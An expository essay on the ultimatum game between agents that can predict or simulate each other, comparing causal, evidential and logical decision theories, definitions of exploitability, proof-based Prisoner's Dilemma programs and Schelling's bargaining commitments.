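# Exploiting a predictable agent in the ultimatum game

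## The ultimatum game between agents who can predict each other

The ultimatum game is a two-player bargaining problem. The proposer names a division of a sum of money, and the responder either accepts it or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. Güth and colleagues introduced the game in 1982, and according to *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), researchers have since used it extensively to study how fairness, cultural norms and emotion affect people's decisions.

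Decision theorists care about the game for a different reason. The responder moves last, but the proposer's best offer depends on how the responder will answer. If the proposer can predict this answer, then in some sense it influences an offer made before it, and theorists disagree about whether a rational responder should take this into account.

The proposer offers the responder x dollars out of $10, where x is a whole number. If the responder accepts, the responder gets x dollars and the proposer keeps 10 − x. If the responder refuses, both get zero. There is no counter-offer or second round, and the players never meet again, so neither has a reputation to protect. Each player wants only to get as much money as possible.

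The ultimatum game resembles any bargain in which each side can deal only with the other. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* gives the example of a town with one used car for sale and one buyer. The seller values the car at $5,000 and the buyer at $8,000, so a sale creates $3,000 of value, and almost any price in between leaves both better off. A buyer who offers $5,300 and refuses to go higher is offering the seller a tenth of the gain, equivalent to offering $1 in the $10 game.

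### Policies and equilibria

A responder's strategy specifies an answer to every possible offer, including offers that nobody will make. The proposer needs to know all of these answers to choose the best offer. Suppose one responder accepts anything from $1 up and another accepts only $4 or more. Both would accept $5, but a proposer who knows how they would answer every offer gives the first one $1 and the second one $4.

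The responder's strategy is an acceptance policy, a rule a(x) that gives the probability of accepting each possible offer x. If the proposer offers x, the proposer's expected payoff is (10 − x) · a(x) and the responder's is x · a(x). Even if the responder never randomises, the eleven offers from $0 to $10 allow 2,048 different policies, most of which make little sense. In *Ultimatum game*, Aleksanyan, Allahverdyan and Bardakhchyan (2023) exclude many of these by assuming that the probability of acceptance never falls as the offer improves and that the responder always accepts the best available offer. They note that the second assumption is not trivial.

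A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, such that neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In the ultimatum game, every division of the $10 is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. For any amount x up to $10, if the responder's strategy is to accept x or more and refuse anything less, the proposer can do no better than to offer exactly x, and the responder, when offered x, can do no better than to accept.

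Game theorists usually narrow this down with subgame perfection, which requires a strategy to be optimal at every point the game could reach, whether or not play ever gets there. Once an offer of $1 is on the table, accepting brings $1 and refusing brings nothing. The same goes for every positive offer, so a subgame perfect responder accepts them all, and the proposer offers the smallest. (At $0 the responder is indifferent. Treating that tie as a refusal makes $1 the smallest offer that goes through.)

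The mechanics are easier to see in a smaller version of the game, where the proposer can offer only $5 or $1. The responder then has four deterministic policies, with the following payoffs (proposer's first).

| | Accept both | Accept only $5 | Accept only $1 | Refuse both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer $5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Offer $1 | 9, 1 | 0, 0 | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the responder's policy is "accept both", the proposer offers $1 to keep $9 rather than $5. The responder cannot do better than accept, so this is an equilibrium. The policy "accept only $5" gives a second equilibrium, because the proposer would get nothing by offering $1 and so offers $5, and the responder has no reason to change a policy that brings $5. A third equilibrium pairs the $1 offer with the perverse policy "accept only $1", but it ends in the same split as the first. Aleksanyan and colleagues leave out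 the perverse policy and count two equilibria, but with or without it there are two pure equilibrium outcomes, the even split and the low offer.

Subgame perfection rules out "accept only $5". Under that strategy, refusing $1 costs the responder nothing because the proposer never offers it. If the proposer did offer $1, the responder would give up a dollar for nothing by refusing, so Aleksanyan and colleagues class the refusal as a non-credible threat. Subgame perfection also rules out "accept only $1", which involves turning down $5. That leaves "accept both", and the proposer's best reply is to offer $1.

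The argument is correct under its assumption that the responder decides only after the offer arrives. People often refuse low offers, and a responder who could commit in advance to refusing them would change the outcome.

### How one agent can predict another

The subgame perfect proposer already predicts the responder's choice, but only by assuming that the responder, like any money-maximiser, will prefer a dollar to nothing. A proposer might also know the procedure this particular responder uses to decide.

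If the responder is a computer program, the most direct method is to run it. The proposer offers a copy of the program $1, sees whether it accepts, tries $5, and then makes the real offer. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay a fee to simulate the other and learn their actual move before choosing. According to the paper, this works only if the simulated program is the one that later plays, not a fake or an older version, and cannot tell the simulation from the real game. A program that could tell them apart could accept $1 in the simulation and refuse it in the real game.

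Simulation also fails when the proposer and responder each decide by simulating the other, because every simulation starts another one inside it and neither program finishes.

An agent can avoid this by reading the other program's source code and looking for a mathematical proof of what it will do, instead of executing it. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) analyses programs of this kind in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. One of these programs cooperates if it finds a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects.

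Two copies of this program cooperate with each other for large enough k, although the reasoning looks circular because each cooperates only if it first proves that the other does. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and around 95% guessed that the search would run out and the programs would defect. The proof that they cooperate uses a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, is roughly that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself.

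A proof search can fail if its length limit is too low. A search limited to ten-character proofs can't even prove that a program that always defects will defect, because any proof of that is longer. Similarly, a proposer searching for a proof that the responder accepts $1 could find none, even if the responder would have accepted.

The two methods are closely related. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that a completed simulation is a concrete proof of what the program does. They also argue that agents usually lack full access to each other's code. An agent might be able to query another without seeing inside it, or might know only that the two come from the same family of models. Even an agent that has the other's code may not understand it. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), the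 only open tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's source code took place in 2013, and its top three finishers ignored the opponent's code and played at random.

A proposer that can't read the responder's code has to predict the responder from its past behaviour, for example by guessing at a program that would produce it. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) describes ROTE, a system that represents the agent it observes as code. In one test, ROTE watched 20 steps of a scripted agent with a pattern such as patrolling counterclockwise, then had to predict that agent's next ten actions in a different environment.

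This kind of inference has a limit that more data of the same sort will not remove. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved bounds on how far an agent's record determines what it will do in new circumstances, assuming the agent is competent and picks the best action according to some internal model of the world. In their example, a medical AI knows exactly how its treatments work on ordinary patients, and doctors want to use it on patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by a second drug. Two internal models can fit everything observed so far and still make opposite treatments best for the new patients. The record rules out no actions in this example, though in other cases it rules out some, and at best all but one.

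The same problem arises in the two-offer game. A proposer who has seen a responder accept $5 a hundred times cannot tell whether its policy is "accept both" or "accept only $5", because a responder with either policy would accept $5. To find out, the proposer would have to offer $1 or know something about how the responder reasons.

### Choosing when someone has predicted the choice

Newcomb's problem is the standard test case for how an agent should reason when someone else has already predicted the result. Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after the physicist who devised it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). An agent can take both of two boxes or only the opaque one. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor foresaw that the agent would take it alone, and nothing if the predictor foresaw the agent taking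 both. The predictor fills the boxes and leaves before the agent chooses. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets the predictor's accuracy at 99%.

According to all the theories below, the agent should maximise expected utility, the sum over outcomes o of U(o) · P(o if a), where U(o) is the value of the outcome and a is the option under consideration. The theories differ in how they define "if".

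Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, given what is already settled. The agent's choice can't change what is in the opaque box. If that box is full with probability p, taking it alone has an expected value of $1,000,000 · p, and taking both boxes adds $1,000, whatever p is. A CDT agent therefore takes both, and usually leaves with $1,000 because the predictor predicted this and left the opaque box empty.

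Evidential decision theory (EDT) replaces the causal probability with the ordinary conditional probability P(o | a), so it recommends the act with the highest expected value when the act itself is treated as evidence. Taking only the opaque box is evidence that it is full, and has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both boxes is evidence that the opaque box is empty, which lowers the expected value to $11,000. An EDT agent therefore takes only the opaque box. Kment argues in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that Newcomb cases support CDT but other published examples support EDT, and that a new account is needed to handle all of them correctly.

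In Gary Drescher's transparent version of the problem, both boxes are see-through. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. Under CDT, an agent that sees two full boxes should still take both. The same is now true under EDT, because the agent can already see the million and leaving the $1,000 behind would no longer be evidence of anything good. However, agents that follow either theory will hardly ever see the second box full.

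Updateless choice means sticking with the policy that looked best before any observation was made. Before looking, the agent compares rules for what to do on seeing each possible arrangement of the boxes. With a 99% accurate predictor, the rule "leave the $1,000 if both boxes are full, otherwise take what there is" is worth $990,010 on average, and the rule "always take everything" is worth $11,000. An updateless agent picks the first rule and follows it even when it can see the million. Updatelessness specifies the standpoint from which to evaluate options, but it still needs an account of what would happen if the agent chose each one.

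Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories that supply one. An LDT agent chooses as if it were deciding what its algorithm outputs wherever anyone computes or predicts that output. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose functional decision theory belongs to the family, compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one giving a different answer to the same sum. So when the agent imagines taking both boxes, it must also imagine that the predictor expected this. It therefore takes one box in the ordinary problem and leaves the $1,000 behind in the transparent version.

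Arbital's formula for LDT is also updateless, because the algorithm selects a whole policy and then applies it to whatever the agent observes. The formula's weakness is that it depends on what would follow if the algorithm had produced a different output. That is logically impossible, and nobody has a general method for reasoning about it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of their theory compared with CDT.

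### Who gains from prediction

The responder in the ultimatum game is in much the same position as the agent with two transparent boxes. The responder can see the offer, which the proposer has already made and may have based on a prediction of how the responder would react to it.

Depending on the game, the ability to predict another player can help just one of the players, help both or hurt both. Kovařík and colleagues show that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the ability to simulate the other player can help only the player who has it. In another of their games, it helps only the player being simulated. Both can gain in a game where an investor can pay $7,000 to test a company's AI before trusting it with her $100,000. In one equilibrium, she ends up $16,250 better off on average than if she had walked away, and the company ends up $25,000 better off. Both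 lose in a game where one potential business partner could simulate the other's choice of password and would then empty their joint account, because the other foresees this and never agrees to the business.

In the two-offer game, a proposer's ability to predict the responder can hurt or help the responder, depending on the responder's policy. If the proposer discovers that the responder will accept either offer, it offers $1 and keeps $9, where a less certain proposer might have offered $5 to be safe. If it discovers that the responder will accept only $5, it offers $5, where a less certain proposer might have gambled on $1 and left both with nothing.

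## How a low offer is extracted, and when that counts as exploitation

A proposer that can predict the responder finds its best offer with a short search. It predicts the responder's reply to each possible offer, starting at $1 and going up. It then makes the first offer the responder would accept, because any higher offer would leave the proposer with less.

If the responder accepts anything from $1 up, the search ends at once and the proposer keeps $9. If the responder refuses anything below $5, the search ends at $5 after passing over the four lower offers. If the responder refuses anything below $9, the proposer offers $9, since keeping $1 is better than keeping nothing.

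If the prediction is uncertain, or the responder randomises, the proposer has to calculate its expected payoff, (10 − x) · a(x), for every offer x and choose the offer with the highest. Suppose the proposer is sure that the responder will accept $5 and thinks there is a 60% chance that it will accept $1. The expected payoff is $5 from offering $5 and 0.6 × $9, or $5.40, from offering $1. So the proposer offers $1, even though this will leave both players with nothing 40% of the time. The $1 offer has the higher expected payoff whenever its chance of acceptance is above 5/9, or about 56%.

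To get a low offer accepted, the proposer needs only a model of the responder, and no power over it. The proposer makes no threats, and the responder is free to refuse. The rules do give the proposer the right to make the only offer, but this is true with every responder, including those that get $5 or $9.

### Why the responder takes the dollar

A CDT responder accepts an offer of $1 because accepting causes it to have $1 and refusing causes it to have nothing. It may know that the proposer offered only $1 because it was predicted to accept, but refusing now would change neither the prediction nor the offer. The forum post *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* makes the same argument with $100 that can be split to the cent. Becky, who follows CDT, accepts one cent, and Adam, who knows she will, keeps $99.99.

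An EDT responder would do better than a CDT responder if it had to answer before seeing the offer, because EDT treats an agent's own choice as evidence of what a predictor foresaw. Suppose the proposer has already made its offer, based on a prediction, and the responder must write down, without seeing the offer, the lowest amount it will accept. Writing "$9" is evidence that the proposer predicted "$9" and offered that much, so an EDT responder writes "$9". A CDT responder writes "$1", because whatever the offer is, a higher minimum can only cause it to miss out.

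In the ordinary game, the responder sees the offer before choosing, which removes the advantage. Once an EDT responder has seen a $1 offer, it is certain of the offer whether it accepts or refuses. Refusing is no longer evidence of a better offer, so it accepts. EDT's recommendation changes for the same reason in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) note in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that an EDT agent in that problem would pay, before seeing what the boxes contain, to commit itself to taking one box.

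There may be an exception for CDT when the proposer predicts by simulation. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends CDT and holds that taking both boxes is right if the predictor works from statistics about categories of people. But he thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view, which identifies a mind with what it does rather than what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious and could not tell that it was a simulation. The agent might then be the simulation, whose choice does cause the box to be full or empty, so CDT recommends taking one box.

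The argument carries over to the game in which the only offers are $5 and $1. Suppose the proposer simulates the responder's reply to $1 and offers $5 if the simulation refuses. A responder that sees $1, and thinks it equally likely that it is real or simulated, expects $1 from accepting. Refusing gets it nothing if it is real but causes the proposer to offer $5 if it is simulated, so refusing is worth $2.50 on average and a CDT responder refuses. This assumes that the simulated responder cares about what the real one will receive. The reasoning also does not protect the responder from a proposer that reads its source code, or reasons that a money-maximiser prefers a dollar to nothing, because neither method creates a second responder.

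### Four meanings of "exploitable"

A responder that takes $1 while the proposer keeps $9 looks exploited, but writers use "exploited" for several failings. The three responders from the start of the section can serve as examples. One accepts any offer of $1 or more, one refuses offers below $5, and one refuses offers below $9.

In one sense, an agent is exploitable if an opponent can push it below its guaranteed minimum, which is the most it can secure whatever the opponent does. In the $10 game this minimum is zero, because the proposer can offer $0. No responder ever gets less than zero, so the responder that accepts anything is not exploitable in this sense. If anything, it is the safest of the three. When the rules forbid offers of $0, accepting anything guarantees $1. The other two responders would refuse $1 and get nothing if a proposer offered it by mistake, so by this standard they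 are the exploitable ones.

An agent is exploitable in a second sense if it accepts a series of deals that together lose it money, either for certain or on average. A series that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The ultimatum responder stakes none of its own money, so it cannot lose any. A responder that accepts any offer gains $100 over a hundred games in which it is offered $1.

A third sense of exploitation compares the outcome with a fair point. It comes from *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, a 2013 forum post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-developed functional decision theory. In the post, two agents that know each other's source code play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Four rounds of mutual cooperation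 give each agent 12, and four rounds of mutual defection give each 8.

Suppose one agent finds that the other will defect once and cooperate three times, provided that the first agent always cooperates. The first agent would get 9 and the second 14. Although 9 is better than 8, Yudkowsky thinks a rational agent should obviously refuse, because otherwise anyone who knows its source code will offer only this bargain. His definition assumes that some method, which he calls "magical", has already identified the fair outcome. A rational agent should then do worse than the fair outcome only if its opponent does too. If bargaining fails, it should do worse than the Nash equilibrium only if its opponent does too. Yudkowsky notes that this rules out giving in to blackmail.

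The second half of the definition needs adjusting for the ultimatum game, where every division is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. The natural substitute is the outcome with no deal, in which both players get nothing. With $5 as the fair point, the responder that accepts anything is exploitable, because it gets $1 and the proposer gets $9. The responders that refuse anything below $5 or below $9 are not exploitable, because when they turn an offer down, the proposer also gets less than $5.

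Yudkowsky's argument for his definition is about incentives, and it suggests a fourth sense, in which an agent is exploitable if an opponent gains by treating it badly. In the ultimatum game, this means some offer below the fair point gives the proposer a higher expected payoff than the fair offer would. Against the responder that accepts anything, the proposer gets $9 by offering $1 but only $5 by offering $5. Against the other two responders, the proposer gets nothing for any offer below $5.

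| Responder | Split (proposer first) | Can fall below its guaranteed minimum | Accepts deals that lose money | Gets less than $5 while the proposer gets more | Rewards offers below $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts anything from $1 up | 9, 1 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Refuses below $5 | 5, 5 | Only if $0 offers are forbidden | No | No | No |
| Refuses below $9 | 1, 9 | Only if $0 offers are forbidden | No | No | No |

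The last two columns agree for these responders, but they need not. A commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* imagines a "5%-Bot" that offers 5% of the sum to everyone without thinking. A responder that accepts does worse than the fair point while the bot does better. But it has not rewarded the bot for anything, since the bot would have made the same offer to a responder that refused. The commenter concludes that even an updateless responder should accept. (Whether a proposer could profit by turning itself into such a bot is another matter.)

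The two senses can also differ when the responder randomises. A responder that accepts $4 half the time will sometimes get an unfair split, with $6 going to the proposer. But the proposer expects only $3 from offering $4, so it has no reason to make that offer if the responder would accept $5. Yudkowsky allows for something similar in his four-round game. He says an agent should refuse a bargain that gives it 11 and its opponent 13, but may accept one that gives it 10 and its opponent 11, because the opponent then gets less than the 12 it would get from a fair bargain.

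The fourth sense also covers harm to third parties, if proposers can't tell responders apart. Another commenter on the forum post asks whether anyone would still refuse one cent in a single game between anonymous strangers. The reply is that if people accept one cent, everyone gets offered one cent. In the $10 game, suppose a fraction q of responders accept anything and the rest refuse below $5. Offering $1 to a stranger then earns the proposer an average of 9q dollars, while offering $5 earns $5. If more than five in nine responders accept anything, proposers do better by offering $1, and the responders who refuse it get nothing.

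None of the four senses measures how much an agent earns. A responder that refuses every offer is unexploitable in the last three senses but earns nothing. The responder that refuses anything below $9 does very well against a proposer that predicts this and gives in, but badly against an equally stubborn one. The proposer that gives in is exploitable by Yudkowsky's definition because it gets $1 while the responder gets $9, even though the same search lets it exploit another responder.

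### Unexploitable programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, give a definition that is easier to check. They study programs that play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's source code. A program X is unexploitable if no program Y defects against X while X cooperates with Y.

This definition doesn't need a fair point, because it refers only to the two moves. With Yudkowsky's payoffs, it is equivalent to the first of the four senses. A program can guarantee itself 2 by defecting, and it gets less only if it cooperates with a program that defects. In that case it gets 0, and this is the outcome the definition rules out.

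A program that always defects is unexploitable, and so is CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Barasz and colleagues want a less narrow program, because two CliqueBots defect against each other if their encodings differ in any detail. FairBot, like the proof-searching program that Critch and colleagues analysed, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. If its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot is also unexploitable, and two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different languages.

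FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw, since FairBot would earn more by defecting. Their improved program, PrudentBot, adds a second check. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. Like the proposer's search from $1 up, the second check tests whether the other player would put up with bad treatment. PrudentBot is unexploitable. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it exploits exploitable programs such as CooperateBot by defecting against them.

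The definition does not transfer directly to the ultimatum game, where accepting a bad offer never takes the responder below its guaranteed minimum. One could call accepting "cooperation" and a low offer "defection", but deciding which offers are low would again require a fair point. The resulting rule would also be stricter than Yudkowsky's, because it would forbid ever accepting $4. Both rules would count (9, 14) in the four-round game as exploitation, but for different reasons. Yudkowsky objects to that bargain because the total is unfair, although 9 is above the 8 that the agent can guarantee. Under Barasz and colleagues' rule, applied round by round, it would be exploitation because the agent cooperates in one round while its opponent defects.

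### A seller who profits from predicting a CDT buyer

No responder in the ultimatum game loses money, so the game is not an example of exploitation in the second sense. Oesterheld and Conitzer constructed the Adversarial Offer as an example for CDT.

A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer cannot randomise in a way she can't predict.

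Whichever box the buyer chooses, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted the choice and left that box empty. The box is therefore worth 0.25 × $3, or $0.75, on average, so a buyer who pays $1 for it loses an average of $0.25. An EDT buyer reasons this way and buys nothing.

A CDT buyer does not treat his own choice as evidence of what the seller predicted. Before deciding, he assigns probability p₁ to her having predicted B1, p₂ to B2 and p₀ to neither. B1 contains money unless she predicted B1, so it contains money with probability p₀ + p₂. Likewise, B2 contains money with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more. According to CDT, buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1, or $0.50. The buyer takes it and immediately regrets it, because he can infer from his choice that the box is probably empty.

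The seller only has to predict which of the two boxes a CDT buyer will take slightly better than random guessing, which would be right half the time. She can then make a profit by adjusting the prize. With 60% accuracy, for example, she could set the prize at $2.25. The buyer would still expect to gain at least $0.125, and the seller would earn $0.10 on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer turn the average loss into a certain one by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer will face the Adversarial Offer on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the deal for $0.20. The buyer could keep all his money by declining on both days. On Monday, however, a CDT buyer treats his Tuesday choice as he would anyone else's. He knows that he will buy a box and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays the $0.20 to cancel.

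The ultimatum game resembles the Adversarial Offer in some ways. In both, one player predicts the other and then sets terms that the other treats as settled. Neither player is coerced, and predictors have a reason to seek out CDT agents.

The differences matter more, though. The buyer ends up poorer than if he had bought nothing, while the responder ends up a dollar richer. Any decision theory earns less than some rival in a problem designed to reward the rival, so earning less is weak evidence against a theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer think it is much worse to give away money that one could have kept. By that standard, the $1 split is not in itself a strong objection to CDT. It is an even weaker argument for EDT, because an EDT responder that has seen the offer also accepts the dollar, whereas an EDT buyer buys neither box.

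The two agents also differ in whether they regret their choice. As soon as the buyer chooses a box, he wishes he had taken the other one. The responder has no regret, because accepting $1 is still the better act after it learns that it will accept.

### What defenders of CDT reply

Many of the replies are about unpredictability. A buyer who secretly tosses a fair coin to choose a box finds $3 at least half the time and gains $0.50 or more on average. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) grants that artificial agents can almost always randomise independently in practice, but prefers a theory of choice that doesn't depend on it. The independence is essential because, as *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) points out, if the seller predicts by running a copy of the buyer, randomising helps only if the copy's coin can land differently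 from the buyer's.

Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that CDT never requires a buyer to toss the coin. A CDT buyer is willing to toss it only when he thinks the two boxes are equally good. A buyer who instead breaks ties alphabetically still follows CDT, and he loses money. They also describe a seller who empties both boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin. Tossing it then causes a loss of about $1, so no CDT buyer does. Against the claim that CDT agents would be unpredictable anyway, they cite programs whose source code the seller knows and people playing rock-paper-scissors. By October 2020, one online bot that predicts players' moves from their past ones had played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

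Neal thinks the ban on randomising begs the question. In a related problem, the participant also bets on whether the predictor was right. Neal argues that anyone who reasoned through this problem by CDT would go back and forth until the result was effectively random, so forbidding this would amount to forbidding CDT. He leaves open whether the argument extends to the Adversarial Offer.

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz rejects the version of CDT that Oesterheld and Conitzer attack. In his view, an option must have the highest expected utility at the moment of choosing, when the agent's beliefs already reflect what it is inclined to do. Buying either box fails this test, as does buying nothing, so the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay on Monday. If the seller can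 foresee this, Schwarz thinks that no choice is stable. He finds it intuitive that buying nothing is still better than buying a box, but he could also accept that rationality doesn't settle what to do in that case.

Schwarz has more trouble with a case from J. Dmitri Gallow, in which an agent takes one of three boxes and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next. The predictor has arranged the contents so that the next box contains $100 more than the one the agent holds, whether the agent expects to swap or to keep its box. CDT therefore recommends swapping every time. But if the predictor foresaw the swap, the new box contains nothing, and the agent has spent $60 that an EDT agent would have kept. Schwarz compares this to Newcomb's problem, where the setup simply puts CDT agents at a disadvantage.

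Other replies change how CDT handles risk or uncertainty. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, shows that in similar problems, where CDT seems to recommend a gamble over a safe option, it does so only if the agent is risk-neutral. A defender of CDT can therefore adopt risk aversion or dismiss the intuition in favour of the safe option as irrational. Risk aversion gives limited protection against the seller with two boxes. With 75% accuracy, she can raise the prize to $3.99 and still make a profit, and only a quite cautious buyer would turn down what looks to him like at least an even chance of winning $2.99 against losing $1.

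Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a more robust fix, in which the buyer uses several probability distributions and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Under one distribution B1 is probably empty, and under another B2 is, so he buys neither. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

One could also reply that the other theories are no better off. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a predictor who takes money from an EDT agent. The agent trades on the stock market, and an honest researcher who has its source code sends it a message, worded so that paying him would be evidence that a feared scandal is not real. Paying looks cheaper than a scandal, so the agent pays. The researcher foresees this and sends the message when there is no scandal. More generally, according to the PhilArchive abstract of Gerard Rothfus's *Evidence, Causality, and Sequential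 Choice*, the assumptions used to argue that CDT and EDT are inconsistent over time would also be grounds for rejecting every other theory that satisfies two attractive postulates.

Most of these repairs would make no difference to a CDT responder that has just received an offer of $1. Accepting is a sure gain, so caution doesn't change its choice, and it has nothing to be undecided about. The exception is what Oesterheld and Conitzer call policy-CDT, in which the agent follows the plan it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. If the responder could have committed itself before the proposer made its prediction, it would have chosen to refuse low offers, so under policy-CDT it refuses them now. But policy-CDT needs a definition of "beforehand". Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine an agent that decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, is scanned by a predictor on Friday, and faces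 Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If "beforehand" means before the first decision, the agent takes one box on Saturday, but only because it happened to have a decision about a peppermint before the scan.

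## Committing in advance to refuse

A CDT responder accepts $1 because refusing would come too late to change the offer. If it could commit to refusing low offers before the proposer made a prediction, the proposer would foresee the refusal and have reason to offer more.

Schelling (1956) gave the classic account of this tactic in *An Essay on Bargaining*, which became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. He argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls getting the idea from reviews of a game theory book he had not read, and then seeing it in practice all the time during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

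In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this, but the buyer would like to pay only $16,000. Saying that he won't go higher wouldn't convince her, because he would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller has seen the bet, she can sell for $16,000 or not at all, and the buyer never has to pay the forfeit.

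The bet's weakness is that the third party can cancel it. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell for $16,000 if the third party refuses, which would leave the third party with nothing. Schelling suggests that betting with many people would make this harder, since the seller would have to bring them all into the negotiation.

His other examples rely on limits to a negotiator's authority. A buyer might act for a board of directors that has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. Union officials who want $2 and expect an offer of $1.60 might stir up their members until the officials would lose their positions if they settled for less than $2.

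The bet commits the buyer to one maximum price, but a responder in the ultimatum game has to commit to an answer for every offer. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, call such a rule a conditional strategy and trace the idea to Schelling's essay. They study games in which both players submit such rules and both get the worst payoff if the rules are incompatible. With two players, any outcome that gives each at least its guaranteed minimum can be an equilibrium. In the ultimatum game this includes every division of the $10, so being able to commit conditionally does not by itself favour the responder; the outcome also depends on who commits first.

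### The responder as leader

Game theorists call a player who commits first a Stackelberg leader, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed two firms choosing how much to produce. The leader fixes a strategy, and the follower sees it and picks the best reply. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a leader who can commit to a randomised strategy gets at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium of the game in which both players move at once. (This takes for granted that a follower with two equally good replies picks the one the leader prefers.)

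In the ultimatum game, the proposer always acts first, but the responder can commit first. If the responder decides only when the offer arrives, the proposer is the leader and keeps $9. If the responder has already fixed its policy and the proposer can discover it, the responder is the leader.

Suppose a CDT proposer can simulate an updateless responder. It tries offers from $1 up in simulation and finds that the responder refuses everything below $9, so it offers $9 and keeps $1. An EDT proposer would do the same.

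The responder chooses this policy by comparing its options before it sees any offer. Since the proposer will offer the least that the responder accepts, the responder sets that minimum as high as it can while leaving the proposer a reason to make the offer. If the responder demanded $10, the proposer would keep nothing whether or not it met the demand, so the highest safe demand is $9. The updateless responder doesn't need a bet or a board of directors to hold it to this policy, because it always follows the policy that looked best beforehand.

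A CDT responder would also arrange this outcome if it could act before the proposer makes its prediction. Binding itself then would cause the offer to rise from $1 to $9, so the responder would pay anything under $8 for a device that bound it.

The advantage therefore goes to the player whose opponent adapts. Either the proposer or the responder gets $9 if the other simply takes the best available option. If both try to commit, they may end up with nothing.

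### Games in which one player can simulate the other

Kovařík and colleagues study this reversal in general. In their simulation games, one player can pay a cost c to simulate the other, learn the other's move, and make the best reply to it. The other player doesn't know whether they were simulated.

If c is high enough, nobody simulates and the game is unchanged. If c is negative, meaning that someone pays the simulator to simulate, it always does so. The simulated player is then the leader, because it can count on a best reply to whatever it chooses. When c is zero, there can be further equilibria in which the simulator sometimes doesn't simulate.

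In one of their games, this makes the simulator worse off. The simulator chooses a row and the simulated player chooses a column. Each cell lists the simulator's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player chooses Left, which is better for it whatever the row player does. The row player replies with Down, and the payoffs are 2 and 1. With subsidised simulation, the column player chooses Right. The row player foresees this, and its best reply is Up, so the payoffs are 1 and 2. The simulator loses a point despite the subsidy.

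In an ultimatum game where the only offers are $5 and $1, both the even split and the low offer are equilibrium outcomes without simulation. If someone pays the proposer to simulate the responder's policy, only the even split remains an equilibrium outcome, because the responder's best policy is then to accept only $5.

By contrast, both players can gain in the trust game between the investor Alice and the company with the AI. If Alice hands over her $100,000 and the AI cooperates, they earn $50,000 and split it. If the AI defects, the company takes all $150,000. Without simulation, the company defects with high probability and Alice keeps her money in the bank.

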